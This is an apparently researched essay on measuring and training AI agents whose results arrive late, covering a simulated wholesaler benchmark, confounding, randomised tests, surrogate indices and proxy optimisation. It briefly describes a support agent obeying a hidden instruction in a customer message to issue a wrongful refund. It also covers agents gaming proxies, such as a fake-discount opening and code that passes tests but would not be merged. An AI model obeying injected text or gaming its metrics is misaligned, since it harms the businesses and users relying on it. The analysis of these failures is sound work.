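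The mistake can make the worse choice look better. Suppose the sales company alternates each quarter between opening message A, which wins 12% of deals, and message B, which wins 10%. Customers take a quarter to decide, so the 6,000 sales from A arrive while the agents are using B, and the 5,000 sales from B arrive while they are using A. A manager who compares each quarter's sales with that quarter's message will conclude that B is better, and more data will only make the manager more confident in that conclusion.

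A good sales database prevents this error because it links each signature to a deal and each deal to its messages. The risk is greater when nobody records which decision led to a consequence, as when a restaurant orders a little less each week because last month's deliveries came up short.

### A simulated wholesaler

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes of Oro AI, a San Francisco company, tested current models on this kind of problem using SMB Bench, which simulates a 90-day quarter at a fruit and vegetable wholesaler. They describe it in a November 2026 preprint, *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*.

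The model buys the firm's stock. Each morning it starts a new conversation, carrying over only its own notes. It can search the firm's records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and update its notes. The firm sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and six regular restaurant and catering accounts. If stock runs short, the model can have an account's missing goods bought locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The score is the change in the value of the business at the end of the quarter.

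Some of the harm from a bad order is hidden at first. Sales records don't count shoppers who find an empty shelf, so demand looks lower than it is. Bansal and colleagues ran each of six businesses under three conditions that look identical on the first morning. In normal quarters, customer accounts tolerate short deliveries. In customer-loss quarters, they respond by ordering less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short reduce the accounts' volume by two thirds. In supplier-shock quarters, the accounts react the same way, and from day 21 the cheapest supplier also delivers late and cancels orders.

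Sixteen models each played the 18 resulting tasks three times, which gave 859 valid runs. For comparison, Bansal and colleagues wrote a fixed buying rule that bases orders on recent sales, adjusted for empty shelves; a scripted expert that protects every account from the first day; and a solver with knowledge of the future. The table gives average profit per quarter for these three and some of the models.

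| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 | | |
| Scripted expert | $10,795 | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
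| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

Only the three models above the fixed rule in the table beat it on average, and none did so in every run. GPT-6 Astra's $1,337 lead excludes computing costs of about $213 per run at list prices. The gap between the last two columns is more informative than the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 was $650 behind the rule in normal quarters and almost $8,000 behind when short deliveries had late consequences.

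Bansal and colleagues then examined nine of the models and found that all nine bought less than the fixed rule, by between 5% and 42%. In 136 cases a model wrote a demand forecast for a product, and in 107 of them it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. GPT-6 Astra wrote that broccoli had sold out seven days in a row, then let it run out on nine of the next ten. When the researchers reran such episodes with the orders that the models' notes had called for, the business did better.

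The models were even slower to connect falling orders with their own past deliveries. Accounts reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters, and a model made that connection in writing in 69 of them (21.4%). In only 12 quarters (3.7%), the model also extended protection to all six accounts within three mornings. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but did not act within three days in any of them. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not turn protection on until day 71.

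These percentages understate how capable the best models are, because a model that protects every account from the start has no shortfalls to diagnose, yet its quarters still count among the 323. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon was already protecting everything the accounts ordered, and GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of it. Notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acts. But the other models had plenty of room to improve, and none of the nine reliably increased protection more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones.

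One run of Gemini 4 Argon identified the cause quickly. It had protected two accounts on day 2 and left four exposed. On the morning of day 10, it compared the two groups, found that orders had roughly halved in the exposed accounts but held steady in the protected ones, and protected the other four. In one run, Grok 4.7 wrote that it would leave protection off until it observed customers ordering less. Because the penalty is delayed, a drop in orders would always appear too late to prevent the damage.

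### Training on the last thirty days

Bansal and colleagues also tried to teach an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better, but their first attempts failed. Rewarding good daily orders of a single product raised the daily score but lowered the quarter's profit, because products share trucks, storage and cash. Training an earlier Qwen model to copy 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs produced a buyer that broke down in 17 of 24 trials and never beat the original run.

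The method they settled on is a policy gradient with a single final reward, over a shorter stretch of time. They restored the state of an old run on some morning between day 60 and day 85 and let the model play on to the end four times. An attempt scored R = 1 if it finished properly and made more profit than the old run, and R = 0 otherwise. Each action in an attempt then got the weight

(R − R̄) / R̄

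where R̄ is the average score of the four. If one attempt in four succeeds, its actions get +3 and the others get −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the group teaches nothing, which happened in 8 of the 16 groups.

Using the dollar result as the reward worked worse than using a yes or no, although it carries more information. An attempt that crashed was scored as a loss of around $65,000, which lowered the average of the four attempts so much that the other three looked excellent even when they were poor. The model learned to produce long answers that often crashed. Over four updates, the share of runs that finished fell to 69%, compared with 94% for the yes-or-no reward.

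The successful training used 64 attempts, and so at most 64 bits of information from final results. Afterwards, on a sixth business that it had not seen, the model withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times a quarter instead of 5.8, and the number of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in twelve to one in twelve. This fits the view that a few bits of well-targeted feedback can considerably improve a model that is already competent. The model had become more consistent in acting on the effect of empty shelves when it noticed it. It was no better at noticing the effect, which it mentioned about 85% of the time both before and after training.

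The average loss shrank by $1,489, from $5,984 to $4,495, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. On the fifth business, which the researchers used for development, written instructions turned the model's $8,599 loss into a $1,216 profit. Training added another $1,203, which was well within the noise. People had written those instructions after studying the records of the first four businesses, so people did much of the credit assignment in this experiment.

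The trained model's remaining losses came from ordering too little stock. To keep its promise to protect customers, it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of that spending took place while affordable wholesale offers were available. The cost appeared on the morning of the purchase, days after the ordering mistake that caused it. Bansal and colleagues suspect the model ordered too little because one of their own instructions told it to keep stock low so that products would sell before their price was cut.

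A simulator can show that a model overlooks a delayed effect, but not how real customers behave. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls any human-built simulation a small world compared with the real one, and Javed adds that such a simulator improves only when a person notices that it is wrong. SMB Bench draws on public data for shoppers' demand, but uses a hand-written rule for how restaurants react to short deliveries. A model trained on the benchmark learns that rule, whether or not real restaurants follow it.

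The simulated buyer also had an easier time than a real one working out why orders fell. Bansal and colleagues considered a version in which demand fell for outside reasons, but dropped it because it reduced profits too little in most of the businesses. The simulation was therefore designed so that when an account's orders collapsed in a customer-loss quarter, short deliveries were the cause. A real restaurant may also order less because its own business is slow or because a rival wholesaler has offered better prices, and these causes can look the same as short deliveries in the sales records.

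## Separating the agent's effect from other causes

To find out whether short deliveries drove a restaurant away, a wholesaler would have to know what the restaurant would have ordered if every delivery had been complete. It can't observe that, because the restaurant only goes through the quarter once. The causal effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened under another action. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, write it as

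Y(a) − Y(a′)

where Y(a) is the outcome if the system takes action a, and Y(a′) is the outcome if it takes a′ instead. For the sales agent, a might be opening with a discount and a′ opening without one. Only one of the two ever happens in a given deal, so the company can't calculate the effect for a single customer. It can estimate the average effect over many deals, but only if the customers who got a discount were otherwise like those who did not. If a third factor influenced both the agent's action and the outcome, the comparison suffers from confounding.

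### How records of real work mislead

Suppose half of a quarter's 50,000 customers are keen and half are doubtful, and the agent offers discounts mostly to the doubtful ones.

| Customers | Deals with a discount | Won | Deals without | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 5,000 | 850 (17%) | 20,000 | 3,000 (15%) |
| Doubtful | 20,000 | 1,000 (5%) | 5,000 | 150 (3%) |
| All | 25,000 | 1,850 (7.4%) | 25,000 | 3,150 (12.6%) |

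The discount raises the win rate by two percentage points for both kinds of customer, yet discounted deals have a win rate 5.2 points lower overall. An agent trained on the totals would learn to stop offering discounts. Frauen and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that choose which language model answers each query. If the system sends the hardest queries to the largest model, that model can have the lowest average score even if it is the best.

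People choose tasks for coding agents in a similar way. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers mainly give them repetitive, well-structured work such as documentation and testing. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that maintainers merged 76.8% of agents' pull requests and 82.8% of humans', and names the choice of tasks as a possible cause of such differences. Documentation is easier to get merged than most work, so the gap might be wider if agents and humans did the same tasks. Comparisons like this may also count some agents' work as human. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) identifies agents by the traces they leave, and acknowledges that some of its "human-authored" pull requests may involve an agent that left none.

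Staff also repair agents' work, and the result is then recorded as the agent's own. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had given feedback or added their own changes in 56 of them. Those 56 included 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167. Codex users may make their repairs before opening a pull request, so the pull request wouldn't show them.

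All of these problems appear together in customer service. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent at Taobao, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent handled only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats, and a human worker took over when it got stuck or the customer became frustrated. A customer's rating therefore depended on the problem, the agent and the worker's intervention. The researchers could measure the agent's effect because Alibaba randomly chose which of 647 workers would supervise it. The agent shortened the average chat, but ratings for the eligible chats fell substantially. Workers with the agent also paid more attention to the chats they handled themselves, so the agent affected those chats too.

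Other changes that coincide with a deployment can also be mistaken for the agent's effect. If the sales company deploys a new version in April and the win rate rises from 10% to 11%, the rise is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But customers may have had new budgets in April, or a rival may have raised its prices. Running a million copies of the agent would give a more precise measurement of the combined effect, but still wouldn't separate the causes.

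### What a randomised test costs

The company can remove confounding by choosing at random which deals open with a discount. Both groups will then have about the same share of keen customers, new budgets and cheap rivals. Random choice also roughly balances causes that nobody thought to record.

The price is the number of deals it takes. For a win rate near p and a difference of δ, each group needs about

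n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

deals. With that many, the true difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives the company an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual 5% significance test. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, the company needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.01² = 14,400 deals per group, or 28,800 in total, and the fleet handles that many within a quarter. To detect a rise to 10.2%, it needs 360,000 per group. Each group alone would take more than seven quarters of the whole fleet's deals, and the two together would take over three and a half years. Ten such improvements in a row would raise the win rate to about 12.2%, but the company would probably have replaced the model before it could confirm even one of them.

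Online shops have far more customers, who also decide sooner. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a series of randomised tests at an online retailer. One test, of AI-written product descriptions, included 4.8 million consumers. Cursor could likewise run A/B tests of Composer quickly because users react within the hour.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a test of a sales agent, Javo, on 100 websites. Between 1 May and 30 September 2026, the test randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a general-purpose model with the same interface and tools, or to no AI agent. On 20 sites, some visitors got the site's human staff instead. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no AI agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). This comparison counts every visitor assigned to each group, including those who never opened the chat, so the groups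 remain comparable.

The comparison with human staff is weaker. Among visitors who sent a message, 11.26% of those who chatted with Javo bought something or became a customer in some other way, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. But the two groups saw different chat windows, and Javo was identified as an AI in its window, so different kinds of visitors may have decided to write. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, works for the company that sells Javo, so independent tests would be valuable. The company froze the model on 24 April and deducted refunds until 30 October, so a single result took just over six months, even though many purchases in this business take minutes.

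Randomisation also depends on people's cooperation. In August 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began a trial that randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task done by experienced developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Among ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. It expects this problem to grow as the tools improve, so a useful agent may be especially hard to test.

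### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertisers have faced the same measurement problem for much longer. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 randomised experiments with online advertisements for large American retailers and financial companies. The campaigns cost $2.8 million in total, and the median one reached more than a million people. Most people bought nothing while a few spent a lot, so in the median campaign the standard deviation of individual sales was about ten times the mean.

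Their representative campaign costs 14 cents a person. If half of each sale is profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents a person to earn a 25% return. Average sales are $7 a person, with a standard deviation of $75. Putting 75² in place of p(1 − p) in the sample-size formula gives about 735,000 people per group, which is only enough to show that the advertisements had some effect.

Estimates of the return were therefore very imprecise. The median confidence interval was about 100 percentage points wide, or "over 100" in the published version of the study (Lewis and Rao, 2015, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*). With an interval that wide, a measured return of 25% could mean a true return anywhere from -25% to 75%. Only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return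 from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger.

Comparing people who happened to see an advertisement with people who did not is much cheaper, but Lewis and Rao show that it can be very misleading. An advertisement that costs half a cent per person pays for itself if it leads to one extra sale, with a profit of $30, for every 6,000 people who see it. They calculate that if the people who saw it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, this difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect. Ten percentage points is a large difference, but a much smaller one could still hide the effect. If 1% of people normally buy the product, and those who saw the advertisement were already a tenth more likely to buy it, the difference would be six times the effect.

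The sales agent's effect is easier to measure than the effect of these advertisements. With a win rate of 10%, the standard deviation is only three times the mean, and the agent conducts the whole sale, so it can plausibly make a bigger difference. Detecting a one-point gain takes about a fiftieth of the sample that the representative campaign needs. If the company cared about revenue instead of win rate, and its contracts varied widely in size, the difficulty would be closer to what the advertisers face.

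Measuring for longer can make an estimate less precise. Lewis and Rao point out that in advertising tests, the random variation in people's total spending grows roughly with the square root of time. Adding a week improves the estimate only if the advertisement's effect that week is at least about half its average over the previous weeks. Effects usually fade, so short tests are often more precise, although they miss later effects.

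A sale that takes a long time to close has a similar problem. Suppose a new opening message raises the share of customers who want to buy from 20% to 22%, but half of those customers drop out over the next 90 days because of budget cuts, rivals or a change of manager. The company then sees the share who buy rise from 10% to 11%. It would have needed about 6,400 deals per group to detect the original difference, but it needs 14,400 to detect the smaller one.

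### When copies compete for the same customers

A randomised test gives the right answer only if the treatment of one group does not affect the other. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) reviews evidence that markets often fail to meet this condition. Suppose the sales company gives half its copies a new opening message, and copies from both halves sometimes contact different departments of the same customer. The new message wins 250 extra sales, all from customers who would otherwise have signed with a copy using the old one. The test then shows 2,750 sales against 2,250, or 11% against 9%. The company would think the new message had raised its sales rate by two percentage points, but total sales are still 5,000 and would stay at 5,000 if every copy used it.

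Several companies have found errors of this kind in their own tests. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites an analysis of an eBay email campaign in which ignoring competition between the two groups roughly doubled the apparent effect. Airbnb tested a higher booking fee on some listings, but guests could choose other listings instead. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) reports that the resulting error was at least 32.6% of the estimated effect. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (2023) shows that such errors can make a change that lowers profit appear to raise it, or the reverse.

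One remedy is to randomise whole clusters, so that every copy dealing with the same customer or region uses the same message. This requires a larger sample, because deals within a cluster tend to turn out alike. With 50 deals per cluster and a correlation of only 0.02 between them, the company would need about twice as many deals. Even the test for a one-point rise would then need 57,000, more than the fleet handles in a quarter.

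Another remedy is a switchback test, in which the whole fleet alternates between two messages. *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that the test is unbiased only if one period has no effect on the next. A delivery service can switch every few hours, but the sales agent's deals stay open for 90 days. The company would therefore have to leave long gaps between periods and could switch only a few times a year.

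### What logs can show without an experiment

The company can still learn something from deals in which nobody randomised anything. The standard method, inverse-propensity weighting, applies the importance ratios used for stale data to an imagined policy that always takes action a. It estimates the result of that policy as

V(a) = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ)

N is the total number of deals, and the sum covers only those in which the agent took action a. Yᵢ is the outcome of deal i, and e(Xᵢ), the propensity, is the probability that the agent would take action a in the recorded situation Xᵢ.

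In the discount example, the agent offered discounts to 20% of keen customers and 80% of doubtful ones. Each of the 850 discounted sales to keen customers gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each of the 1,000 to doubtful customers gets 1/0.8 = 1.25. The weighted total is 5,500 sales, or 11% of the 50,000 customers. The same calculation gives 9% without discounts, so the method recovers the true two-point gain. As with stale data, the agent must have tried each action in every kind of situation. The records must also include every cause that influenced both the action and the outcome.

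It is easier to record what influences an AI agent's choices than what influences a human salesperson's. A salesperson may offer a discount because of a customer's tone of voice, which no database contains. The agent can respond only to its input, which the company can store along with the probability of each choice. If a customer has a secret reason to refuse, it can affect the agent's choices only through messages in the log. But the company has no such record of why staff gave the agent certain customers or took over certain deals.

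Developers often don't store the probabilities and have to estimate them later. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) estimated them for a pilot with 23 sessions, and its estimates for the agent's choice of tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 20% into an estimate of 4%, which would raise the weight from 5 to 25. The study evaluates one turn at a time and does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value.

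If important causes are missing from the records, no formula can recover the exact effect. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) states that this is impossible without some limit on how strong the hidden causes are, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) notes that bounds without such a limit are typically too wide to be meaningful. Researchers therefore assume a limit, Γ, on how far a hidden cause could change the odds of an action. In *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), Ishikawa, He and Kanamori explain how to find the worst result consistent with that limit.

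Suppose staff, not the agent, chose who got the discounts, and their unrecorded impressions could at most double or halve the odds of a discount. The propensity of 20% could then really be anywhere from 11% to 33%, and the weight anywhere from 9 down to 3. If every weight can vary this way, the win rate could be anywhere from 7.4% to 18.3% with discounts and from 7.7% to 11.7% without them. These ranges overlap, so the company can't tell whether discounts help. The uncertainty multiplies across the decisions in a long task. If a hidden cause could change the odds of each of forty decisions by 10%, the weight of a whole deal could be wrong by a factor of up to about 45.

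A small randomised experiment can be more useful for comparing models than a very large log. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, studied users who choose their own model. People who like short summaries, for example, may pick a concise model and also rate it more highly. The paper proves that a randomised experiment measuring how users score different outputs, combined with a replay of every model on stored inputs, is enough to compare the models fairly. The logs are useful only for making the estimate more precise. In a summarisation test built from real model outputs, 2,000 logged ratings helped when there were only 20 randomised ones. With 200 randomised ratings, the method that ignored the logs did slightly better than the methods that used them.

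Their proof covers only tasks with a single exchange. The sales company could replay a new model on the first enquiries that customers sent in January and score its answers. It couldn't replay the rest of each conversation, because the customers would have replied differently to different messages.

### Rerunning the agent's own steps

When developers can rerun an agent and its environment, they can test causes directly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a support agent that reads a hidden instruction in a customer's message and issues a refund it should have denied. The step that issues the refund only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Language models do poorly when asked to identify the step that caused a failure by reading the transcript, with a best accuracy of about 14% on one benchmark.

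Shah's software instead returns to a chosen step, lets the agent decide again, and runs the rest of the task many times. Redoing an early, harmless step can also change the result, because the agent then makes every later decision again. The method therefore identifies the cause as the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the result. In an artificial three-step task with a known cause, it picked the right step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes related methods that delete a step or replace it with a better one.

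These methods find only causes within the agent's own work, and they work only when developers can reproduce everything else. Shah used simulated tools and left out real ones with side effects. The sales company could rerun its agent from the twentieth message of a lost deal, but it would need a simulated customer to reply.

### Research projects happen once

Research has most of these problems at once. Suppose a laboratory wants to test whether an AI agent doubles the share of its projects that lead to a confirmed finding, from 10% to 20%. Even for an effect this large, the formula gives 144 projects per group, or 288 in total. A laboratory that ran 20 projects a year would need more than 14 years, and the agent, the staff and the field would all change in that time. The laboratory couldn't run each project twice, once with the agent and once without, because the second attempt would benefit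 from the first. Separate teams wouldn't stay independent either, because the team without the agent could read the other team's papers.

Credit for shared work is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the facts. If a finding needed both the agent's idea and a colleague's measurement, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent gives the agent all the credit, and the same comparison for the colleague gives the colleague all of it too. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, Shah divides the blame equally using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. Calculating these values requires rerunning the task with different steps held fixed, and a laboratory can't rerun its colleagues' work this way. Other groups may also take years to confirm or refute the finding.

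Many research questions are smaller than a project, though, and researchers can often answer them within days by ablation, which means removing one component, rerunning the experiment and seeing how much the result changes. Both runs can start from the same weights and use the same data, so a difference of a few points may be clear after a handful of runs. Khatri and colleagues used ablation to measure how much calculating a model's last layer more precisely improved training. Tannenbaum built Javo from an open model and includes that model in its benchmark tests, because any gain over it must come from the company's own training.

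In round 4 of the protein experiments, GPT-5 received better materials, better tools and an extra paper. Ablation could also have separated the effects of these three changes. Testing every combination would have taken eight versions of the round, which the laboratory could have run in parallel if it had enough machines.

Ablations are harder to use for the largest decisions. Frauen and colleagues note that developers usually can't afford to retrain a full-sized language model for every candidate mixture of training data, so they rely on rules of thumb and small experiments, which may mislead them about the full-sized model. Ablations also test only components that have already been built. An agent trained on ablation results could learn within days which changes improve a model's score, but it would have to wait much longer to learn whether it had chosen a worthwhile question.

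## Using early signals in place of late outcomes

A score that arrives within days is worth training on only if it predicts the result that arrives months later. Economists and medical researchers have long faced this problem. A change in class sizes may take decades to affect earnings, and a cancer trial may take years to show whether patients live longer. Researchers therefore often use proxy signals, which they call surrogates, such as test scores or tumour size.

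### Combining several signals into one prediction

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome. They use two sets of records. The historical set contains the early signals and the outcome of many past cases. The experimental set contains newer cases, in which researchers chose between two actions, usually at random, and have so far seen only the early signals. The historical set gives the surrogate index:

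μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S is the early signals, X is whatever researchers knew about the case beforehand, and E is the average over past cases with the same S and X. The estimated effect of the action is then

average of μ(S, X) with the action − average of μ(S, X) without it

The index closely resembles a value function.

In the sales example, half of all customers agree to a meeting and 20% of those buy. Suppose past deals also show that 35% of customers who meet buy if their finance manager attends, and 10% buy if not. A new opening message raises the share of all customers who agree to a meeting from 50% to 60%, but lowers the share of all customers whose finance manager attends from 20% to 15%. The company would predict from meetings alone that the win rate will rise from 10% to 12%. The index with both signals predicts a win rate of 0.15 × 35% + 0.45 ×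 10% = 9.75%, so the new message is probably no better than the old one.

The method gives the right answer under three conditions. The comparison must be free of confounding, which random assignment ensures. The same early signals must predict the same outcome in the historical and experimental cases. And the action must affect the outcome only through the early signals, so that once S and X are known, knowing which action was taken doesn't help predict Y. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this last condition, called surrogacy, in 1989, according to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026).

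### Nine years of employment from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside county had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group. Over the next nine years (36 quarters), the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the late Riverside results and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. They predicted each person's employment over the nine years from personal characteristics and the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments.

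| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far, in points | Nine-year effect predicted by the index, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect. Anyone who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the true effect by more than 80%, because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. The index's standard error was also about 35% smaller than that of the nine-year measurement, because the index leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

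With three quarters of data or fewer, the index was much too low, and a direct test showed that surrogacy did not hold. Athey and colleagues could run this test only because they had the nine-year results. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched late outcomes in past studies, for use in similar new studies. The method still left a wait of 18 months, and somebody had to follow the historical group for nine years first.

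A company can also use an index to choose its actions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for choosing which customers to target and checked them against 18 months of revenue. From the second month on, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on all 18 months. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

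### Drugs that corrected the signal and killed patients

The best-known failure of a surrogate came to light in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce premature beats. Doctors therefore gave many of these patients drugs that suppress the beats, expecting to save lives.

The trial's researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose premature beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs were probably causing fatal heart rhythms while suppressing premature beats.

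The drugs therefore also affected the outcome in a second way, which the count of premature beats did not capture. Counting the beats more accurately, or in more patients, would not have revealed it. Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions for their method cannot be tested without data on the action, the signals and the outcome for the same cases. They also show that if the action changes the outcome by at most c among cases with the same early signals, and the other conditions hold, the estimate is wrong by at most c. For example, if an opening message could change the win rate by up to one point in either direction in ways the sales company does not measure, a predicted gain of half a point could be anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of one and a half.

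Surrogacy can also fail because of hidden causes, even if the action affects the late outcome only through the early signals. People with a lot of free time use a website more in their first week and are also more likely to be using it six months later. Estimates based on the site's records therefore exaggerate how much an extra hour in the first week helps to keep a user. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that a change can then raise early use and still lower retention, which researchers call the surrogate paradox.

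Such reversals seem to be uncommon in ordinary product tests. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) summarise a workshop of 26 experts, including staff from 15 online platforms. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. Reversals tend to involve pricing, aggressive selling or the quality of content. For example, Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies usually stop tests with very large effects early, so few long-run results exist for those tests.

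### Why optimising against a proxy is harsher than measuring with one

The Netflix tests measured changes that people had designed to improve the service. A training algorithm, by contrast, searches for any action that raises the score, including the rare ones for which the score is wrong.

Even random errors matter more once someone chooses by the score. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with variances v and e. An option that scores z above average is then, on average, really better by

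z × v / (v + e)

Choosing the winner still helps, but if the errors vary as much as the true values, half of its apparent advantage is luck.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the sales agent could use 1,000 different openings and the company counts each meeting as 20% of a sale. This predicts the win rate well for 999 of them. The other opening promises a discount that does not exist, so 90% of customers agree to a meeting and none of them buy. If the company only wants to estimate the average win rate of all 1,000 openings, this error raises the estimate by only 0.018 percentage points. But the false discount has the highest predicted win rate, 18%, so an agent trained on the prediction would learn to use it in every deal and sell nothing.

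The trick would not show up in the company's historical records, because nobody had made that promise before. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar risk on platforms. Past tests may show that people who are active after seven days are usually active after 60, but a team could raise the seven-day figure just by sending a notification every seven days. Optimising a proxy can therefore break the relationship that made it useful. Something similar happened when Composer's broken tool calls escaped Cursor's penalty, and when better daily scores in SMB Bench came with lower quarterly profits.

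### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents commonly train on automated tests, which are fast and cheap to run. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared such tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what code enters a project. It used solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, written by agents dating from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests.

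Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review human-written pull requests as a baseline. If they accepted only 70% of those, for example, an agent with a 35% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. According to daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. After the adjustment, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the solutions that passed. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts that share at half to two thirds, depending on the model.

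The maintainers objected to more than style. The Decoder notes that many of the rejected solutions did not fix the underlying problem and that others broke unrelated code. METR points out that the agents could not revise their work after a review, as human developers can, so the results do not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The study also has weaker evidence that agents improved more slowly in the maintainers' judgment than on the tests, as one would expect if AI developers were optimising for the tests. Newer agents may do better on both measures.

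Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works just as well. An agent trained on such tests would learn to guess the original author's solution.

Early and late measures also diverge across the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Some of the extra code may not have reached a release yet, and downloads depend on demand as well as quality. Still, a company that judged its coding agent by the amount of code written would greatly overestimate how much more software people were using.

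### Learning from what users do next

A customer's replies to the sales agent are another early signal. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn the user's next message into a training signal without asking anyone for a rating. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a request x with a response y.
2. The user sends another message, o.
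3. The software shows the model both x and o and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original response.
4. Training makes tokens more likely if their probability rose, and less likely if it fell.

The weight on token i is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o) − log π(yᵢ | x)

where both probabilities also take account of the earlier tokens in the response. Suppose a user wants a one-word answer, gets a full sentence and complains. Knowing about the complaint, the model would be less likely to write the extra words, so those words get negative weights. An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

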